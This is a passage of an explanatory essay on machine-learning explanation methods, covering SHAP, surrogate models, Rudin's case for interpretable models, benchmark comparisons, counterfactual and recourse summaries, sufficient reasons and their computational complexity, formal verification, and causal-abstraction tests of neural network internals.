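Many scientists want a single number for how much each feature matters. They often get it from SHAP, a local explanation method that borrows from game theory a way of sharing out credit among players. SHAP compares the model's average output when it knows only some of a person's features with its output when it also knows one more. To leave a feature unknown, it replaces the person's value with values from other people and averages the results. Let $v(S)$ be the average output when the features in $S$ are known. With two features, the first one's SHAP value is

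$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\bigr].$$

With more features, the method averages over every possible order of revealing them. Researchers then get a global score by averaging the absolute value of $\phi_1$ over every person in the dataset.

This measure can find a feature that partial dependence misses. For $f=x_1x_2$ with $x_2=\pm1$ unrelated to $x_1$, the first bracket is zero but the second is not, and the global score is half the average distance of $x_1$ from its mean. The score doesn't show whether the feature helps or harms people, or which other feature it combines with. Plotting the individual SHAP values helps only partly. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, found that in plots for a model of who survived the *Titanic*, passengers with the same value of a feature had very different SHAP values, and the plots didn't show which other features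 caused the difference.

Researchers often discard features whose average SHAP value is close to zero. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can remove a feature that the function depends on, even if the average is exactly zero. In their counterexample, all the data lie on a ring and the function depends on both features, but the first feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring. Computing SHAP values involves replacing a feature's value with values from other data points. This creates points off the ring, and the function's values at those points cancel out its dependence on the first feature.

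Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing anything, so that the calculation covers all the combinations that SHAP uses. If a feature's value is zero for every such combination, the model really doesn't depend on it. They also prove a version for small averages. Suppose the model has $d$ features and outputs between 0 and 1, and the average after shuffling is at most $\varepsilon$. Then there is a function $g$ that doesn't use the feature and satisfies

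$$\mathbb E\bigl[(f(x)-g(x))^2\bigr]<d^2\varepsilon.$$

A similar bound holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular way of approximating SHAP values, with an additional error term.

This guarantee holds but is weak. With ten features, an average of 0.01 gives a bound of 1, which any two functions with outputs between 0 and 1 satisfy. Even an average of 0.001 allows a typical difference of about 0.3. The expectation also includes people whose feature values have been shuffled, so the error could be larger for real people. An auditor may therefore conclude from a tiny score that the model could do without the feature on average, but not that the feature never decides anybody's case. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP explanations are uninformative about other people's predictions when the model may be a decision tree of any depth, and become informative only when the depth is small.

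According to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), different importance measures often give drastically different scores when features are highly correlated, depending on how they fill in the unknown features.

### Imitating a complex model with a simple one

A surrogate is a simple model that an engineer fits to imitate a complex one. The engineer runs the complex model on many cases and trains a small decision tree or a list of if-then rules on its answers, ignoring what really happened to the people. The result is a set of rules that anyone can read. Engineers usually measure fidelity as the share of new cases on which the surrogate $s$ and the model $f$ agree:

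$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\bigl[s(x_i)=f(x_i)\bigr].$$

A surrogate can have high fidelity and still omit an important rule. Suppose a bank's model refuses every self-employed person and approves everyone else who earns £45,000 or more. Of 1,000 applicants, 80 are self-employed, and 50 of those earn at least £45,000. The surrogate "approve everyone who earns £45,000 or more" agrees with the model on 950 applicants, so its fidelity is 95%, but it is wrong about all 50 self-employed people who earn that much. If the bank gave one of them this rule as an explanation, she would probably think a clerk had refused her by mistake.

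A tree with one more test would capture this exception. But a complex model may have hundreds of exceptions that each affect a few people, and no small tree could include them all. Engineers can also measure fidelity separately for different groups. Here it is 100% for employees and only 37.5% for the self-employed, but someone has to think to check the self-employed. Engineers could find a reason to check them in the partial dependence of approval on employment, because average approval is zero when everyone's employment is set to self-employed.

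A surrogate may also match a model's predictions while relying on different features. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of models that predict reoffending, most of which use age and criminal record but not race. Because both are correlated with race in the available data, a surrogate could imitate such a model fairly well with a rule that black defendants will reoffend. Rudin thinks ProPublica's journalists mistook a surrogate for the model it imitated when they fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Their comparison of error rates between black and white defendants doesn't rely on that surrogate, so the objection doesn't apply to it. Rudin would call surrogates summaries or trends instead of explanations.

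### Models built to be read

If the simple model predicts well enough, the bank can use it to make the decisions. The fidelity problem then disappears, because the explanation gives the rules that the bank actually applies.

Rudin describes a rule list that predicts whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that the rule list has a similar error rate on the county's data to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

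A program called CORELS found this list by solving

$$\min_f\;\bigl(\text{share of training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong}\bigr)+\lambda\times\bigl(\text{number of rules in } f\bigr).$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Older methods choose rules one at a time and may end up with 200 conditions when five would be enough. CORELS finds the best possible list, using theorems to exclude large groups of lists without trying them, and took less than a minute to find this one. Anyone who reads the list can see that it treats young men differently from young women, and can object to that.

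Scoring systems are equally simple. They add or subtract a few points for each of several facts about a person and convert the total into a risk. One system in Rudin's paper predicts arrest within three years of release. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests gets one point for age and one for the arrests, and the total of two corresponds to a risk of 73.1%. Someone over 40 loses a point. A judge can do the sum in their head, but choosing the best whole-number points is a hard optimisation problem.

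Generalised additive models, like the one Caruana and colleagues trained on the pneumonia records, can express more. They have the form

$$\text{score}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{j<l}f_{jl}(x_j,x_l),$$

where each $f_j$ is a curve of any shape, and many versions leave out the pairs. This is a functional decomposition that stops after the pairs, except that the engineer imposes it from the start. The curves therefore aren't averages that might hide something. Rule C would need a pair term for region and income. The best-known version, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), builds its curves from decision trees.

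Even these models can be hard to read. Koike says EBM curves are often too jagged to compare with what experts know, and proposes a model in which each component is a single smooth hill or valley over two features. For the *Titanic* passenger data, three components were enough for a readable model. One raised the predicted odds of survival for women in first class, another lowered them for adults in third class, and the last raised them for women travelling without a spouse or siblings.

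### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that, for high-stakes decisions, people should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. A surrogate that always agreed with a black box would make the black box unnecessary, and one that agrees 90% of the time is wrong about the black box's output in a tenth of cases. This is less damaging when a bank can run a person's case through both models and check whether they agree about her, though they might agree for different reasons.

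Her more original claim is that people rarely have to give up accuracy to get a readable model, at least for tables of meaningful features such as income or age. In a project to predict failures of New York City's electrical grid, she found that algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the models had a much bigger effect, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions, and fixing these improved the models.

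Readable models also make it easier to take into account facts that the model leaves out. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. With a scoring system, they could see that this factor was missing. Models with fewer inputs also leave less room for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 factors has a 73% chance of containing at least one error, compared with 3% for a rule list that needs only age, sex and prior offences.

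Rudin expects companies to resist readable models, since nobody will pay much for three short rules. She suggests forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

### What readability costs in accuracy

Several comparisons support Rudin's claim about tables. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. The choice of method mattered most for predicting quantities, where EBMs and formulas found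 by automated search did best. For yes-or-no predictions, EBMs had only a slight lead and most other methods were hard to tell apart. The study didn't include opaque models, so it can't show what a bank would lose by avoiding them.

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, did make that comparison, on 51 carefully chosen datasets. Boosted trees were among the strongest competitors. As *Symbolic Branch Networks* (2025) explains, each new tree in such a model corrects the errors of the earlier ones, so people can read any single tree but not the combined effect of them all. Erickson and colleagues tuned each method and combined several versions of it:

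| Method | Type | Elo rating | Average by which the best method's error was lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1569 | 6.4% |
| TabM | Neural network | 1552 | 6.7% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1489 | 7.6% |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1446 | 9.1% |
| EBM | Additive model | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Linear or logistic regression | Weighted sum | 919 | 30.6% |

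An Elo lead of 400 points means an expected ten wins for every loss. The EBM is 240 points behind LightGBM, so it should beat LightGBM on about one dataset in five. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reports a gap of about 160 points in a later version of the leaderboard.

Elo ratings are based on wins of any size, so the last column shows how large the differences are. If an EBM had an AUC of 0.900, a method with 14.4% less error would have 0.914. That gain might be valuable to a large lender, but it is small compared with the damage one undetected asthma rule could do. Tuning matters about as much as the type of model, since XGBoost with its default settings scored 1229, below the tuned EBM.

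Some losses are much larger than the average. When Koike predicted bicycle hire, the typical error was 99.8 for an EBM without pairs, 66.0 for Koike's own model with 15 components, 49.4 for an EBM with pairs and 40.6 for XGBoost. Interactions between features evidently matter a great deal here, perhaps because the morning rush happens only on working days.

The best opaque models are also improving quickly. *Tabular Models Benchmark* (Kalelioğlu, October 2026) compared 13 methods on 19 datasets. The leaders were pretrained models, which learn from many other tables before they are applied to a new one. The best, LimiX-2, had an Elo rating of 1503, compared with 673 for LightGBM and 554 for logistic regression. The benchmark included no EBMs, but if LightGBM is now that far behind, EBMs probably are too.

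The strongest version of Rudin's claim, that choosing a readable model never sacrifices accuracy, no longer fits the evidence on fixed datasets. Rudin could reply that fixed datasets are the wrong test because they exclude the improvements people make after they understand a model. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that reworking the features could change their ranking, but none of these comparisons measured how much readable models gain from it. A ban that applied only when a readable model was equally accurate would also be easy to escape by pointing to a difference of 0.01. Rudin's milder rule would be more useful, because a regulator could ask whether such a small gain justified giving up a readable model.

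### Images, text and thousands of features

Additive models and rule lists need features that mean something on their own. Income is one, but the brightness of a single pixel in a photograph isn't, because an object such as a horse can appear anywhere in the picture. Single words are little better, since "good" in a review counts in favour of a film unless "not" comes before it. Partial dependence and Shapley values have the same limitation when applied to single pixels. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that decision trees, which test one feature at a time, can't outperform neural networks on very large datasets with poorly defined features.

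Rudin and other researchers disagree that this rules out readable models for images. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) lists vision networks that were made readable without losing accuracy, and Rudin suggests models that reason by comparison with known cases. A doctor might learn which earlier X-rays a new one resembles. But the network still determines what counts as similar, and she can't read that part as she would a curve. Rudin also believes that a readable model would have exposed the X-ray networks that relied on the hospital. It might have exposed their use of a printed label, but traces of the hospital were spread over most of the image, with no single feature to notice.

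Tables and decision trees can also grow too large for anyone to inspect in full, even though every part is open to inspection. An additive model with 1,000 features has 1,000 curves and up to 499,500 pairs of features. Billa and colleagues limited their decision trees to six levels because deeper trees can have hundreds or thousands of branching points.

### Matching the method to the need

These methods meet different needs among those that counterfactuals left unmet:

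| Method | Statistical evidence about groups | Cues the model has learned | The rule applied to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence, accumulated local effects | No | Yes, unless interactions cancel out | No, only an average |
| Functional decomposition | No | Yes, including pairs | Only if it has few terms |
| Averaged Shapley values | No | Which features matter, but not how | No |
| Surrogates | No | The common ones | Approximately, and not for the exceptions |
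| Readable models | No | Yes, if the features are meaningful | Yes |

If the pneumonia team had been able to plot partial dependence for its neural networks, it could have checked each feature for suspicious patterns instead of guessing what the networks had learned. But partial dependence is an average, so it couldn't have guaranteed how the networks would behave for every patient. A customer refused by a bank who is entitled to the procedure "actually applied" to her data needs more than an average or a surrogate with 95% fidelity. A readable model could show her the rule itself, but not the bank's reasons for adopting it.

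None of the methods replaces counting outcomes for each group when checking for discrimination. A model that never uses ethnicity has a flat curve and a Shapley value of zero for ethnicity, even if it uses region as a proxy and refuses most minority applicants. A published rule comes closest, because anyone who knows applicants' incomes, regions and ethnicity can apply Rule C and work out how many people in each group the bank will approve. They would still need the bank's records to find out who repaid.

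## Can counterfactuals be widened to cover every case?

A bank that won't publish its rule, or can't summarize it, could still tell applicants more in its letters. It could state how far each counterfactual holds, give one piece of advice to a whole group, or identify the facts that settle a decision whatever else is true of the applicant.

### Letters that state how far the advice holds

Günther and colleagues propose that companies send an explanation card with each explanation, so that people know which conclusions they may draw from it. For counterfactuals, the card covers the assumptions readers tend to make, each of which has an exact definition. Let $x_0$ be the applicant's data, $x_C$ the counterfactual and $t$ the threshold.

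An approval is monotonic in a feature if raising that feature by any amount never leads to a refusal. A counterfactual is stable if it lies inside a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature, where the model approves everyone. It is stable around the input if $x_0$ lies inside a box where the model refuses everyone and the same change would help them all:

$$f(x)<t\le f\bigl(x+(x_C-x_0)\bigr)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ in the box.}$$

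The counterfactual has to lie strictly inside its box, so the nearest approval usually won't do. An income of £45,000 is right on the edge, because the bank refuses people on £44,999. Suppose the bank therefore tells our applicant in North, who earns £30,000, that £46,000 would have been enough. The letter is still the same under all three rules, but the card isn't:

| Rule | Where the advice holds | Who else could follow it |
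|---|---|---|
| A | £45,000 or more, in either region | People on £29,000 to just under £45,000, in either region |
| B | £45,000 to £50,000, in either region | People on £29,000 to £34,000, in either region |
| C | £45,000 or more, in North | People on £29,000 to just under £45,000, in North |

Under Rule B, she would see that the advice doesn't cover the job at £55,000. She still wouldn't know whether the bank would refuse her on that salary, or that £80,000 would get her the loan, because the card describes only one region of approvals.

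Günther and colleagues prove that either kind of box makes a counterfactual informative, even if the bank's function could be any continuous function. Monotonicity alone is not enough, because it covers only a single line through the space of inputs.

The main example is a decision tree trained on the South German Credit dataset. The model refuses an applicant who has no savings, and the counterfactual is a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, any larger sum would also work, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other credits make no difference, but a new job or more dependants might. Applicants under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 Deutschmarks in savings get the same refusal and the same advice.

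A second card, from a tree that predicts income, has a stranger limit. Its advice to someone with a bachelor's degree is to get a master's and work 32 hours a week instead of 25. The advice also holds for longer hours, but only if the person's education doesn't go beyond a master's. Few people would have guessed from the counterfactual that a doctorate might lose them the favourable prediction.

These boxes are easy to find in a decision tree. Each test on the way to a leaf sets a limit on one feature, and together the limits form the box around the counterfactual. To find the box around the applicant, one shifts the first box back by the recommended change and keeps the part that overlaps with the applicant's own leaf.

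A random forest or a neural network has no single leaf to read, and the paper offers no comparable method for them. If the model is complicated, the box may also be so small that almost any other change in the applicant's life would take her outside it. Knowing not to rely on the advice would help her, but she wouldn't have any better advice. The method works best for a decision tree that is too large to read as a whole but has short paths to each leaf. If the tree is small, the bank could just publish the whole tree.

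Günther and colleagues also designed a card for doctors who use SHAP values. It takes the 50 patients most similar to the doctor's patient, varies a feature such as age for each of them, and plots the largest and smallest changes in the prediction as two lines. For a random forest of 100 trees, the lines were so far apart that doctors could not use the SHAP values to judge the effect of age on the prediction. Even when the lines are close together, they cover only the 50 patients tested, and other similar patients could fall outside them.

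### One piece of advice for a whole group

An assessor who wants to know how a model treats everyone it refuses would need thousands of cards. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, introduced a method called AReS that summarises the advice in a short list of rules. Each rule names a group, a present situation and a change. For Rule C, an ideal summary would be:

- In North, if your income is below £45,000, raise it to £45,000.
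- In South, if your income is below £60,000, raise it to £60,000.

This is almost the whole rule, and it shows the difference between the regions that the separate letters hid.

AReS first collects combinations of feature values that occur often in the data (in the experiments, in at least 1% of cases) and builds candidate rules from them. It then looks for a set of rules, at most 20 in the experiments, that fails for few people, covers many, and asks for small changes to features that are easy to change. Finding the best set is too hard, so the program uses an approximate search. Experts are supposed to judge which features are easy to change by comparing them in pairs, but Rawal and Lakkaraju simulated these comparisons with random numbers, so the difficulty scores they report don't measure anyone's real effort.

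The advice worked for 99% of the people whom a neural network had rated unfavourably in the COMPAS data, and for 78% in the German Credit data. For a random forest on German Credit, it worked for only 40%.

Asking everyone in a group to make the same change is wasteful. Suppose a bank that uses Rule A refuses two people, on £30,000 and £40,000. A shared raise has to be £15,000 to help them both, although one of them needs only £5,000. Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023), in *GLOBE-CE*, therefore share only the direction of the change, $\delta$, and let the size of the step, $k$, differ from person to person:

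$$x_C=x+k\,\delta.$$

Their program tries many random directions of equal cost and keeps the one that changes the most decisions. It then tries up to 1,000 step sizes for each person and records the smallest that works. These are the results for neural networks, where a cost of 1 means moving a tenth of the way along a numerical feature's range or switching to another category:

| Dataset | AReS: people helped | AReS: average cost | GLOBE-CE: people helped | GLOBE-CE: average cost |
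|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 51% | 2.31 | 66% | 1.53 |
| German Credit | 73% | 1.6 | 85% | 1.2 |
| Default Credit | 7% | 1.0 | 98.5% | 1.3 |
| HELOC (home loans) | 5% | 1.0 | 93% | 4.3 |

The low costs of AReS on the last two datasets are averages over only the few people it helped. AReS also ran for more than two hours on each, while GLOBE-CE always finished in under ten seconds. In an independent benchmark, *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) also found GLOBE-CE more reliable. GLOBE-CE worked for nearly everyone in a census dataset called Adult, while AReS worked for only 17% of people.

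However, covering more people can require larger changes from them. *GLANCE* (2024) describes a method that uses the same few fixed actions for everyone. With eight actions on the HELOC data, one version worked for 96% of people at an average cost (a measure of the change required) of 24.9, and another worked for 80% at a cost of 8.0.

*Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (Chatzis, Liartis and colleagues, 2026) calculates this trade-off exactly. In its method, SOGAR, a summary is a small decision tree that sorts people into groups, with one action for each group. SOGAR returns every summary that no other summary of the same size beats on both cost and failure rate. Cost is the largest shift in a person's rank on any feature, so moving from the median income to the 80th percentile has a cost of 0.3. For a boosted-tree model of the Adult data, advice from GLOBE-CE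 and GLANCE almost never failed, but its cost was 0.97 and 0.93 respectively, which means moving from near one end of a distribution to near the other. SOGAR's summary had a cost of 0.35 and failed for 17% of people. Chatzis and colleagues chose that summary from thousands because its cost and failure rate had the lowest sum, and then compared the methods partly on that sum, which favours SOGAR.

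They also used SOGAR to audit the model for bias. Of 4,142 optimal summaries, 96.4% were worse for women than for men on the same sum. The gap was smallest among the summaries that rarely fail, so an auditor who used only GLOBE-CE or GLANCE would probably underestimate it. But counting favourable predictions would have revealed a problem much sooner, since the model gave them to 13.5% of women and 44.9% of men.

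Summaries can mislead auditors unless they show how many people each rule applies to. Ley and colleagues built a model in which the hardest change was recommended to women, but 90% of the women it rejected needed only an easy one. Most rejected men needed a harder change than that, so men were worse off on average. Seven of the eight people who saw GLOBE-CE's results described this correctly, but none of the eight who saw AReS rules did. Rawal and Lakkaraju, who developed AReS, warn that errors in a summary can hide a real bias or suggest one that doesn't exist, and they recommend treating a suspicious summary as a reason to investigate further.

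Like a single letter, a shared direction also doesn't show that a larger change can fail. Under Rule B, "raise your income" would work for everyone the bank refuses, including the man on £60,000, who needs another £20,000. But the program records only the smallest change that works, so our applicant still wouldn't learn that a raise of £25,000 would fail.

### Five types of counterfactual

Recourse summaries are approximate. Amgoud and Cooper ask what kinds of exact statement a counterfactual could make. They start from nine conditions that one might want explanations to meet and prove that these lead to five types. Their example is a program that decides where to take a friend, given the weather and her favourite activity:

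| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

A necessary reason is a part of the present case without which the decision would have been different. A sufficient reason, as Amgoud and Cooper use the term, is a set of values that would bring about a different decision. Both can be global, applying to a decision wherever it occurs, or local, applying to one case:

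| Type | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Without these values, the program never makes this decision | "Hot" for the beach |
| Local necessary | Any change to exactly these values changes the decision in this case | "Mild" for a climber on a mild day |
| Global sufficient | With these values, the program never makes this decision | "Reading" against the mountain |
| Local sufficient, sceptical | Values new to this case that rule out its decision in every case | "Hot" for a reader on a freezing day |
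| Local sufficient, credulous | Values new to this case that change its decision, though perhaps not in other cases | "Skiing" for the same reader |

The program would send the reader in the last row to the mountain instead of the cinema if she preferred skiing. But preferring skiing doesn't always rule out the cinema, because the program sends skiers there on mild days.

A global necessary reason can contain only values that all cases with the same decision have in common. All three beach cases are hot, so "hot" qualifies. The program chooses the mountain for climbers on mild days and for skiers on freezing days, and these two cases have no value in common. No value is shared by all four cinema cases either, so neither the mountain nor the cinema decision has a global necessary reason.

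This is also why no method can always give a non-empty explanation, use only facts about the case in question, and give the same explanation for every case with the same decision. For the mountain, that explanation would have to be part of both cases, so it would have to be empty. Amgoud and Cooper list seven such sets of conditions that no method can satisfy together. Anyone designing an explanation has to give up some of these conditions, and most researchers have given up generality. Nearly all existing methods, including the one Wachter and colleagues proposed, produce credulous sufficient reasons, which always exist but guarantee the least.

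A bank could make its letters more useful by stating which type of sufficient reason they contain. Under Rule A, an income of £45,000 is a sceptical sufficient reason, because everyone who earns that amount gets the loan. Under Rule C it is only a credulous one, so our applicant would learn that something besides income matters. She still couldn't detect Rule B this way, because the definitions concern exact values and don't link £45,000 to £55,000.

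### Facts that guarantee a decision

Most other researchers use "sufficient reason" to mean a set of facts that guarantees the present decision whatever the rest of the data, and the term has that meaning from here on. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary journal whose software rejects a paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of its content. This reason explains one rejection, but it also applies to every other paper with those two features. Under Rule C, our applicant's income of £30,000 is a sufficient reason for her refusal. For someone in South on £50,000, a sufficient reason must include both the income and the region.

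Sufficient reasons are closely related to counterfactuals. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a guarantor, and anyone who has both a steady job and no debts. It refuses a man who has debts and neither a job nor a guarantor. There are two minimal changes that would get him the loan:

- find a guarantor
- find a steady job and pay off his debts

There are also two minimal sufficient reasons for refusing him:

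- he has no guarantor and no steady job
- he has no guarantor and has debts

Each reason includes at least one fact that each change alters. Otherwise, the man could make the change without altering any fact in the reason, so the reason wouldn't guarantee a refusal. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) cites the general result, known as minimal hitting set duality. The minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the sets that overlap every minimal change and contain no superfluous fact, and the minimal changes can be worked out from the reasons in the same way. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, derive both the reasons and the changes from a single formula, the complete reason for the decision. For this man, the complete reason is that he has no guarantor and either has no steady job or has some debts.

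Counterfactuals can therefore add up to a general statement if the bank gives the man every minimal change and he knows the list is complete. Even then, he couldn't be sure what would happen if he found both a guarantor and a job. The list shows that a guarantor alone is enough, but he must assume monotonicity to conclude that also having a job would do no harm.

### How hard these reasons are to find

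Barceló and colleagues worked out how the difficulty depends on the type of model, for models with yes-or-no inputs. "Fast" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size:

| Task | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change that alters a decision | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Check whether given facts guarantee a decision | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
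| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Fast | Harder still |

Every known method for solving NP-complete and coNP-complete problems takes enormously long in the worst cases, and most computer scientists believe this is unavoidable. Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a neural network's decision would probably remain hard even with a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly.

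In a linear model, it is easy to check whether a reason is sufficient for a refusal by setting all the other features to the values most favourable to the applicant and seeing whether the score still falls short. In a decision tree, one follows both branches wherever the tree tests a feature outside the reason, and checks whether any path ends in an approval. In a neural network, the features can interact in any way, and 30 free yes-or-no features have about a billion combinations.

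Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for a decision tree, which people regard as readable. But it is easy to find one with no superfluous facts, by starting with everything known about the applicant and dropping facts one at a time, keeping any that are needed. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) reports that this method is quick for both trees and linear classifiers. The resulting reason may still be too long for a person to take in.

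A global sufficient reason is a set of features whose values determine the decision for every applicant. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, point out that it often includes nearly every feature, because it can leave out only those that never affect a decision. They therefore also study a weaker version, which measures how likely a randomly chosen applicant is to get the same decision as another random applicant with the same values for the chosen features.

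For the 100 applicants in each region under Rule C, people in the lowest and highest income bands always get the same decision as others in their band. The 60 people in the middle band agree with each other only half the time. Knowing someone's income band is therefore enough with an average probability of

$$\frac{80\times1+60\times0.5+60\times1}{200}=0.85.$$

Adding region raises this to 1. Bassan and colleagues prove that a set of this kind with no superfluous feature is quick to find for any model, including a neural network, if the average is over a fixed dataset. The equivalent task for one person remains NP-hard. The tasks differ because adding a feature can never lower the average over everyone, but it can lower the probability for an individual. For example, the probability of refusal for a refused applicant in North falls from 55% when we know nothing about her to 40% once we know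 her region.

The global version is easier partly because it guarantees less. A bank could truthfully report that income alone determines the decision with an average probability of 0.85, even if all the exceptions were people in the middle band, for whom region determines the decision. Similarly, a surrogate can have high overall fidelity even if its errors are concentrated in one group.

### Proving a statement about every input

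Checking that some facts guarantee a refusal is a form of formal verification, which means proving that a model has a property for every possible input. A bank might also want to prove that its model is monotonic in income, meaning that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal if nothing else changes. With that proof and her letter, our applicant could safely take the job at £55,000 in North. The proof would rule out Rule B but not Rule C.

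For a linear model, the proof only requires checking that the weight on income is not negative. For an additive model without pairwise terms, it requires checking that the income curve never falls. For a decision tree, one can check every pair of an approval leaf and a refusal leaf to see whether someone in the first could end up in the second by earning more. A tree with 1,000 leaves has at most 250,000 such pairs, which a computer can check almost immediately. If the property fails, the check produces an example, such as a person who gets the loan on £50,000 but not on £55,000.

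Neural networks are much harder. In a common type, each internal unit either passes on its input or outputs zero. Once we know which units are active, the score is a weighted sum, and we can see whether income raises or lowers it. But a network with only 40 units has up to $2^{40}$ patterns of active units, about a trillion. A verification program can rule out many patterns at once, so some networks are far easier than this worst case. Even so, *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* reported in 2022 that formal explanation methods didn't scale to neural networks in practice. A claim about a small box, like the one on an explanation card, should be easier to prove than a claim about all inputs, because many units never switch within the box.

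Finding the closest counterfactual is also hard in the worst case for models that combine many decision trees, but Parmentier and Vidal's exact search is fast on them. It also proves that anyone closer to the applicant than that counterfactual would get the same decision as the applicant.

A developer can avoid much of this work by building a model that is monotonic by design. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* lists monotonic models among those whose sufficient reasons can be found quickly. However complicated such a model is inside, the developer can check whether some facts guarantee a refusal by setting everything else to its most favourable value and running the model once.

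A proof may fail only because the counterexample is a person who could not exist, and the developer then has to exclude such people and try again. Even a successful proof covers only the property that someone thought to state. Trying to prove that asthma never lowers a patient's predicted risk would have exposed the asthma rule, but the pneumonia researchers would have had to think of asthma first.

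## What does looking inside a model add?

Someone who studies a network's internal calculations may find a suspicious pattern, like the asthma rule, without having thought to look for it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a neural network's components compute, and test their answers by intervening on those components.

### Same answers, different workings

Suppose a bank judges self-employed applicants by the better of their last two years' profits. One program compares the two figures and returns the larger. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe a small neural network that finds the larger of two positive numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ by another route:

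$$\tfrac12\bigl[\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)+\max(0,\,x_2-x_1)+\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)\bigr].$$

For profits of £50,000 and £30,000, the three terms are £20,000, zero and £80,000, and half their total is £50,000. The network is right about every pair of positive numbers, so no test on profitable businesses could distinguish it from the first program. But for a man who lost £5,000 one year and £3,000 the next, the terms are zero, £2,000 and zero, so the network returns a profit of £1,000, while the first program returns a loss of £3,000. Anyone who read the formula could have predicted this error, because the third term is zero whenever the two figures add up to less than zero.

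Trained networks also differ in how they do the same task. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that researchers have proposed two algorithms, nicknamed Clock and Pizza, for how small networks learn to add numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock.

If two networks gave the same output for every possible input, an applicant would have no reason to care which one the bank used. How a network works inside matters when it will receive inputs unlike those it was tested on, as the X-ray models did at a new hospital.

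### Activations, features and circuits

When a network processes an input, each artificial neuron produces a number, called its activation, which helps determine the numbers in later layers. An engineer can record every activation and weight, so in that sense, as Geiger and colleagues remark, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. A printout of millions of numbers would come close to Creel's run transparency, but it wouldn't reveal the algorithm.

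Researchers therefore look for larger units. A feature is a pattern of activations that represents something people can name, such as the state of Texas. A circuit is a group of features and the connections through which they produce an output. Features don't match neurons one to one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Tracing* that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. This is probably because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over many of them.

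### Replacing part of a calculation

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to discover what part of a network does. Researchers propose a simple algorithm that the network might follow and guess which activations hold each intermediate result. They then test the guess by replacing those activations with the ones from another input.

One illustration is a network that adds three digits. It might add the first two, store the result at some location, and then add the third. To test this, researchers run the network on (4, 5, 6) and copy the activations at that location into a run on (1, 2, 3). If the location holds the sum of the first two digits, the network should add 9 to 3 and output 12 instead of 6.

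One successful swap proves less than it seems to. Here is what the network would output on (1, 2, 3) if the location held something else:

| What the location holds | No swap | Swap from (4, 5, 6) | Swap from (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First digit plus second | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Second digit plus third | 6 | 12 | 15 |
| First digit only | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| All three added together | 6 | 15 | 18 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 | 6 |

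The second swap can tell the top two rows apart, which the first can't. Geiger and colleagues therefore require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs, which is a million pairs for three digits.

The bottom row shows why intervening on activations is better than just reading them. Researchers often train a small extra model, called a probe, to recover some quantity from a network's activations. But a probe might recover the sum of the first two digits from a location that has no effect on the output. Swapping the activations at that location would reveal this, because the output would stay at 6.

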